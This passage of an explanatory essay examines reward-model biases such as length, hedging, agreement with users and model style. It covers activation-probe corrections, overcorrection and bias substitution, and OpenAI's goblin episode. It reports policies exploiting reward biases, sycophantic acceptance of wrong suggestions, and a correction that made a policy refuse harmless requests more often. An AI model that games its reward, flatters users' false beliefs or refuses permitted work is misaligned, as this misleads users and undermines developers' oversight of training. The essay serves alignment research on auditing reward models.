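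CausalRM was 2.2 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model on familiar mathematics data and 2.6 points more accurate on other mathematics benchmarks. To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred solutions by length and compared each group's average reward. CausalRM's averages barely changed with length, while the other models' averages fell for longer solutions. This is a correlation pooled across different problems, so it doesn't establish that lengthening a given solution would leave its CausalRM score unchanged.

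The sycophancy test changed the text directly, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, and to 30% of each kind at test time. Compared with models trained on clean data, the ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate and CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate.

We can estimate how much of the larger loss the phrase could explain. If the researchers added it independently to each response, 21% of test pairs had it only on the rejected response and 21% only on the preferred one. Suppose the phrase decided all of these rankings and the model otherwise kept its clean accuracy of 70.6%. The change would be

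$$0.21(0-70.6)+0.21(100-70.6)\approx-8.7\text{ points}$$

The actual loss was greater, so the ordinary model must also have become worse at judging everything else, probably because the phrase had predicted so many of its training labels. CausalRM's resistance to this second problem is useful, but it doesn't measure the phrase's effect on the score. The phrase is also only a stock opening, which is quite different from agreeing with a user's false belief.

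### Five reward models and three mathematics answers

Fein and colleagues edited the activations of trained reward models without retraining them. They studied three Skywork-Reward-V2 models that differ in size and base model, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from 2023 based on the language model DeBERTa.

In the test of length, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems 100 times. One correct and one incorrect answer were kept for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct answer with more explanation, more detailed steps and additional context, which raised its average to 477 words. If length has no influence, the reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the longer rewrite.

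The next step is to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the change. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the reward model computes at the end of a response, just before it produces the score. Fein and colleagues average $h$ over the verbose correct answers and over the concise ones, subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

$$p=\frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}}-\bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\big\|\bar h_{\text{verbose}}-\bar h_{\text{concise}}\big\|}$$

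They call $p$ a probe. To correct a score, they remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and equals 1 unless stated otherwise. To remove several biases at once, the method makes the probes perpendicular to one another and subtracts all of them.

In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, say $r=w^\top h$ plus a constant. The corrected score is then

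$$r_{\text{null}}=r-\alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

With $\alpha=1$, the verbose answers used to build the probe get exactly the same average score as the concise ones, because the difference between the two groups' average vectors lies entirely along $p$. So the method removes the average causal effect of this rewrite on the scores of these answers. That effect includes everything the rewrite changed, including any benefit from clearer steps.

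The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model preferred the correct answer, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
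| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy came from favoring verbosity. The correction removed that preference, and its accuracy fell to about chance. The four newer models penalized verbosity, AllenAI's most severely, and the correction recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of them. For the Skywork model based on Llama, the gain of 2.1 points was not statistically significant.

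This experiment changes an answer and rescores it, so it measures an effect on rankings, whereas Kim and colleagues measured an association. For AllenAI's reward model, the correction reduced the penalty for added length in the mathematics answers but raised the already positive correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. Someone judging the correction by that correlation would wrongly conclude that it had made a length bias worse.

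Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly after the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The corrections did little to improve best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems. Average accuracy there rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a different length probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. They did not rewrite these answers, so this version has the confounding that the mathematics version avoids.

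### Unsure answers and answer order

Hedging is easier to isolate than length. Fein and colleagues took four sets of questions and introduced the same answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at preferring it to an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the correction, no model lost more than 1.8 points.

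An ideal reward model would still penalize hedging when the answer is right, but would prefer it when the answer is wrong. On general-knowledge questions that Skywork's Llama model could answer, the correction reduced how often it preferred the direct version of the correct answer from 99.7% to 65.4%. On questions it got wrong, this rate fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. The corrected model therefore distinguishes between the two cases, which the original hardly did, but it now prefers the hedged version of about a third of the correct answers it recognizes.

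All five models also favored answers in certain positions on a list. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the correction reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. It barely changed the figure for Skywork's Llama model, which went from 7.6 to 7.7.

### Biases that the method could not remove

The correction did not reliably remove the preference for agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and kept only the questions that a reward model could answer correctly without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction for agreement made this less frequent for some models and question types, but usually also reduced their agreement with correct suggestions. On mathematics questions, the subtraction raised the rate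 at which AllenAI's model accepted wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. On the mathematics questions it would otherwise get wrong, its rate of accepting correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%.

Part of this is a disagreement about what removal should achieve. If the reward model gave no reward for agreement, a user's suggestion would have no influence, whether right or wrong, so complete removal would also lose some helpful agreement. A developer who wants the model to reward agreement only with good suggestions needs it to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and subtracting one direction can't add that ability. But the rise in accepted wrong suggestions is a failure under either goal.

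Fein and colleagues also report that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across all five reward models. They conclude that no single direction captures style.

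This evidence is weaker than the evidence on length and hedging because nobody rewrote a response in another model's style and rescored it, so Qwen-like responses might score higher because they are better. Fein and colleagues suggest that such biases are hard to correct because the attributes are correlated with quality and with one another. Removing the effect of one attribute may only shift the reward onto another.

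### An internal direction is not a text attribute

The effect of a direction inside a reward model is the change in score when someone alters the activations along that direction and leaves the rest alone. The effect of a text attribute is the change in score when someone alters the text, which may move the activations in many directions at once. If an edit changes the activations by $\Delta h$, and $\Delta h_\perp$ is the part of that change perpendicular to $p$, then

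$$\underbrace{w^\top\Delta h}_{\text{effect of the edit}}=\underbrace{(w^\top p)(p^\top\Delta h)}_{\text{along the direction}}+\underbrace{w^\top\Delta h_\perp}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Suppose that lengthening a reply changes its score by −0.8 points along the probe's direction and +0.5 points through everything else, for a net penalty of 0.3. Removing the direction would leave a bonus of 0.5. The effect from everything else averages zero in the answers used to build the probe, but it need not for other texts or other ways of adding words. For example, a probe built from wordier mathematics solutions may remove little of the effect of friendly filler in a reply about boiling eggs.

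A direction can also carry information that the score hardly uses. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell verbose from concise answers using the reward models' activations. The classifiers were almost perfect for the four newer models and clearly worse for DeBERTa, which had the largest preference for verbosity. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the reward depends on the attribute it detects.

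The same caution applies to suppressing individual neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers in $h$ (or in an earlier layer), so setting it to zero is the same projection with $p$ pointing along a single coordinate. But a model may spread length over hundreds of neurons. Suppressing a few of them would then leave most of the effect in place, and could also remove unrelated information that those neurons carry.

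A sparse autoencoder provides candidate directions without labeled examples, but the attempts in the previous section suggest that it is hard to find the feature that represents the unwanted attribute. Fein and colleagues used differences of averages because these had performed best at detecting concepts on AxBench, a benchmark for such methods. However a developer finds the direction, only rescoring edited texts can establish how removing it changed the attribute's effect.

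### Correcting too much

According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues observed in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect, which hurts performance. Overcorrecting is easy when the right effect of length varies by prompt. Suppose the user wants detail in half the prompts and not in the other half. An extra hundred words should add 1 point in the first half and nothing in the second, but the reward model adds 0.5 points too much in both.

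| | User wants detail | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Effect that people want | +1.0 | 0 |
| Effect in the reward model | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| After removing the average effect | +0.5 | −0.5 |

A correction that brings the average effect from 1 point to zero subtracts twice as much as it should, so the reward model's error is as large as before but in the opposite direction. The model then undervalues detail where people want it and penalizes harmless length elsewhere.

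A correction can also be too strong or too weak. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward models favored higher confidence on questions the models could answer. The table gives the correlation between the two at different values of $\alpha$.

| Reward model | No correction | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
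|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Removing the whole component helped the Qwen model but hurt the two Llama models, whose preference for confident statements was already more closely tied to which questions they could answer. At a strength of 1.5, the correction subtracts more than the whole component, which reverses its sign.

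To detect overcorrection, a developer needs test prompts where the attribute is wanted and others where it isn't. Kim and colleagues' length-controlled accuracy covers only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a reward model that penalized every extra word would score 100% on it.

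## From an effect on the score to the behaviour of the trained model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a 0.1-point lead wins 52.5% of comparisons, so an auditor could easily dismiss an effect of that size. Training can turn it into a large change in behavior. The usual training objective, with its penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model (the reference policy), has the exact solution

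$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose an attribute adds $\delta$ points to every response that has it, and is independent of everything else that affects the score. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses with the attribute, and let $s$ be the part of the score that comes from everything else. Before rescaling, the responses with the attribute have a total weight of $p\,e^{\delta/\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{s/\beta}]$, and the others have $(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{s/\beta}]$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a response from the optimal policy has the attribute:

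$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table applies this to a bonus of 0.1 points for an attribute that starts out in 2.5% of responses.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 16% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 79% |

Doubling every score changes no ranking, but it has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$, because only the ratio $\delta/\beta$ matters. Some training procedures also divide the scores by their standard deviation in each batch, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. If that standard deviation is 4 points, a bonus of 0.1 shrinks to 0.025, and with $\beta=0.05$ the attribute's share rises to 4.1% instead of 16%. An auditor can therefore infer little about training from an effect in points without also knowing $\beta$ and the spread of the scores.

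### Attributes that come with other things

Few attributes are independent of the rest of the response. Shapira and colleagues derive how any behavior changes under this objective without assuming independence. For a yes-or-no attribute $A$ and a single prompt, their result implies

$$\frac{\text{odds after training}}{\text{odds before}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=0\big]}$$

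with both averages taken over the reference policy's responses. Because of the exponential, the highest-scoring responses dominate these averages when $\beta$ is small. An attribute can spread even if responses with it score lower on average, as long as the very best responses tend to have it.

We can apply this to the earlier worked example, in which good content was worth 3 points and length added 1 point to good responses and subtracted 0.5 from poor ones. We treat its 200 responses, half of them long, as the reference policy's answers to one prompt, and set $\beta=1$. Training raises the share of long responses from 50% to 87%. If the reward model ignored length, the share would still rise to 71%, because 80% of the long responses have good content and only 30% of the short ones do.

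So training can change an attribute even if the attribute's effect on the score is zero. A zero effect means only that adding the attribute to a response, while changing nothing else, does not raise the score.

In best-of-N sampling, the number of samples takes the place of $\beta$. An attribute found in 2.5% of responses turns up at least once in 16 samples only a third of the time, so best-of-16 can't raise its share above 33%, however large the bonus. With 64 samples the limit is 80%.

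### What real training changes

The formula can predict enormous changes that no training run would produce. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, putting triple spaces between words raised the scores of some answers by about one point. With $\beta=0.05$, a one-point increase multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the odds of triple spacing were one in a billion before training, the formula predicts it in about a third of responses afterward. But a policy learns only from the responses it samples, and a run that samples a few thousand would almost certainly never include one with triple spaces. Wang and colleagues also caution that a trained policy does not necessarily learn a bias of its reward model.

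Training can also change behaviour more than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes pass/fail rewards. The ideal policy would keep the variety of the reference policy's valid answers, but a real network may be unable to represent that policy. The network can easily learn to put nearly all its probability on one valid answer by making each next token almost certain. The paper predicts that training will drift towards this collapse when $\beta$ is small. An attribute of that answer would then appear in nearly every response, even if its own effect on the score were tiny or zero.

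The penalty for moving away from the reference policy protects only partially. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximizing average reward. The penalty opposes that pressure, but developers have to tune it carefully.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, so it predicts that rewarding an attribute on some prompts won't affect responses to others. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so the attribute can also become more common on prompts where it was never rewarded.

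### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked how often it used certain expressions. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

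The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI had also used a reward signal in training to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff audited this signal by comparing outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal scored the outputs that mentioned them higher.

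This audit is correlational. Comparing outputs within a task removes each prompt's arbitrary offset, but an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much a goblin raised the score. OpenAI doesn't report a direct test, which would replace the goblin in each output with an equally playful metaphor and score the output again.

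There is better evidence that training on the reward made the model mention goblins more often. OpenAI held the personality prompt fixed and found that mentions increased during training, so the prompt's wording can't explain the increase. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to responses without the prompt. But another part of training could have raised both rates, and ruling that out would take a second training run without the Nerdy reward.

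Both results could have occurred even if the word itself had not raised the score. If the reward favored playful answers and some of those happened to mention goblins, mentions of goblins would have spread anyway, in the same way that long responses spread in the worked example when length had no effect on the score.

OpenAI thinks reused outputs strengthened the habit. Outputs from reinforcement learning can become examples for later supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, so the next model starts out mentioning goblins more often. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause,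 so the increase could have come from the data, the reward or both.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was retired, but the model itself had not changed, so the drop only confirms that they were concentrated in that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an instruction OpenAI added for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

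### Where an effect is measured

An audit distribution is the set of prompts and responses on which someone tests a reward model. The policy distribution pairs the same kind of prompts with the responses the trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that corrections for bias often fail because developers measure them on the audit distribution but train on the policy distribution.

One way to measure a reward model's reliance on an attribute is to regress the score linearly on a list of attributes and take that attribute's coefficient. The coefficient depends on the responses in the regression as well as on the reward model. If extra words raise the score up to 200 words and lower it after that, the coefficient on length is positive for a collection of short answers and negative for answers from a policy that has learned to write 300 words. Subtracting the length bonus estimated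 from the short answers would then penalise the long ones even more.

Direct preference optimization is a real example. It uses an implicit reward, the increase in a response's log probability over the reference policy, instead of a separate reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Park and colleagues in which this reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. Even after Park and colleagues added a length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the reward on those responses in 11 of 12 settings.

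Causal effects can shift in the same way. In the worked example, length has an ATE of 0.325 points over the original 200 responses, 55% of which have good content. After training with $\beta=1$, about 98% of the policy's responses have good content, and the ATE over those responses is 0.98 points. The reward model hasn't changed, but the policy now produces more of the responses for which length raises the score most. An estimate that was accurate at the time of the audit would therefore be about a third of the actual effect by the end of training.

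### Four outcomes with identical audits

Lamparth and colleagues classify what happens when a developer removes a reward model's reliance on one unwanted attribute and trains a new policy on the corrected reward. They compare this policy with one trained on the uncorrected reward, and check whether the true quality of the responses changed and whether any other unwanted attribute changed.

| Quality | Other unwanted attributes stay the same | Another unwanted attribute changes |
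|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Their main theorem states that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audit response.

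The proof constructs four cases that look the same in the audit but have different outcomes. We can call its three attributes length, confidence and quality. The reward model gives one point per unit of each, although only quality matters, and the correction removes the points for length. The three attributes are uncorrelated in the audit data.

The cases differ only in the reference policy. All of its attributes follow normal distributions, and the exact solution for the optimal policy then has a simple form. Rewarding length raises average length by $1/\beta$, and it raises any other attribute by $\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that attribute's correlation with length in the reference policy's responses. Removing the reward for length reverses these shifts. With $\beta=1$, the four cases are:

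| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same audit responses, reward model, correction and true quality scores, so each audit score does not change from row to row.

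The argument also applies to causal estimates. In this construction, length adds exactly one point per unit to every response's score before the correction and nothing after it. An auditor with a perfect rewriter would measure both effects correctly but still couldn't tell which row applied without knowing what tends to accompany length in the reference policy's responses.

"Substitution" is a loose name for the third row, where confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as a policy ceasing to exploit one bias and starting to exploit another, but their definition counts any change in another unwanted attribute. Confidence would rise only if longer responses in the reference policy were less confident, perhaps because hedging takes words. With a correlation of −0.5, removing the reward for length would raise confidence by 0.5.

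The theorem also applies only when the audit responses differ from the reference policy's. A developer who audits the reference policy's own responses and knows $\beta$ can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

Audit scores still have some value despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with that of reinforcement learning. Such a score is useful for choosing between reward models, but these correlations are far enough below 1 that a correction could pass its audit and still harm the policy.

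### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a real policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on UltraFeedback prompts, using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from the score and ran each version with four random seeds.

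They then asked each policy general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, along with how likely its answer was to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

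The stronger penalty shortened answers by a sixth, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. None of this happened without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause it. The runs differed only in the penalty and the random seed, so this is good evidence that the penalty caused both declines in this setup. The size of the declines is less certain, as the 95% interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The weaker penalty's effects on accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

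Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the policy learns to gain reward by sounding confident. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. They measured confidence on trivia questions and did not check whether confident wording earned the policy more reward on the training prompts. The penalty may simply have damaged the model's ability to answer, which would be closer to overcorrection.

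The policy's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objected did not change significantly, although length and agreement are related in other data. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement. However, when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, it was not reliably associated with the length of their responses.

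### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on bias mitigation and found that none reports enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation by the survey's definition. For five of the papers, quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of these the evidence comes from retests that Lamparth and colleagues ran themselves. One retest used the probes of Fein and colleagues to correct best-of-64 selection. The correction improved length-controlled win rates for four reward models and lowered them for a fifth.

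Another twelve papers report better policies but don't measure enough other attributes to rule out substitution. These include the counterfactual training paper by Kim and colleagues and the CROME paper. The CROME paper did track answer length and refusals, and its method made the policy refuse harmless requests more often, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The remaining thirteen papers don't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

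This finding concerns missing measurements, so most of the corrections may still work well. The standard is also strict, since a correction that greatly improves a policy counts as contaminated if it also slightly changes the policy's use of bold text. But no paper in the survey measured the trained policy's confidence, which is a serious gap for papers that penalize length.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

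Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers test a correction by selecting responses with best-of-N sampling, or running a short round of reinforcement learning, once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one. Developers should then compare the quality of the two sets of responses and track at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. Because the reference policy can determine the result, the test should use at least two reference policies from different model families. Developers should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, since halving every score acts like doubling $\beta$.

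A second theorem states that these comparisons are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which involve only changes in quality and in the listed attributes. Measuring quality is harder. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who relied on MMLU would have seen no harm. A judge that shares the reward model's preferences would be no better, because it would rate highly whatever the policy had learned to exploit.

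If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction. The full correction was too strong if a weaker version improves quality. If none does, the correction is probably removing something that people want.

An auditor can sample responses at several points in training, make double rewrites of them and estimate the attribute's effect each time. If the effect grows, as it did for length in the worked example, the policy is moving towards responses where the attribute raises the score more. The auditor should also track how often the attribute appears, because it can become more common even if it has no effect on the score.

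Testing many attributes at once produces false alarms, as it does in a search for unknown attributes, so a surprising change needs a second run to confirm it. Tracking a few attributes doesn't rule out changes in the others, and Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to claim only that no substitution occurred among the attributes they measured. A developer tracking only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed the goblins. Comparing how often each word appears in a policy's responses before and after training could have caught them, even if no one had thought to look for that word.
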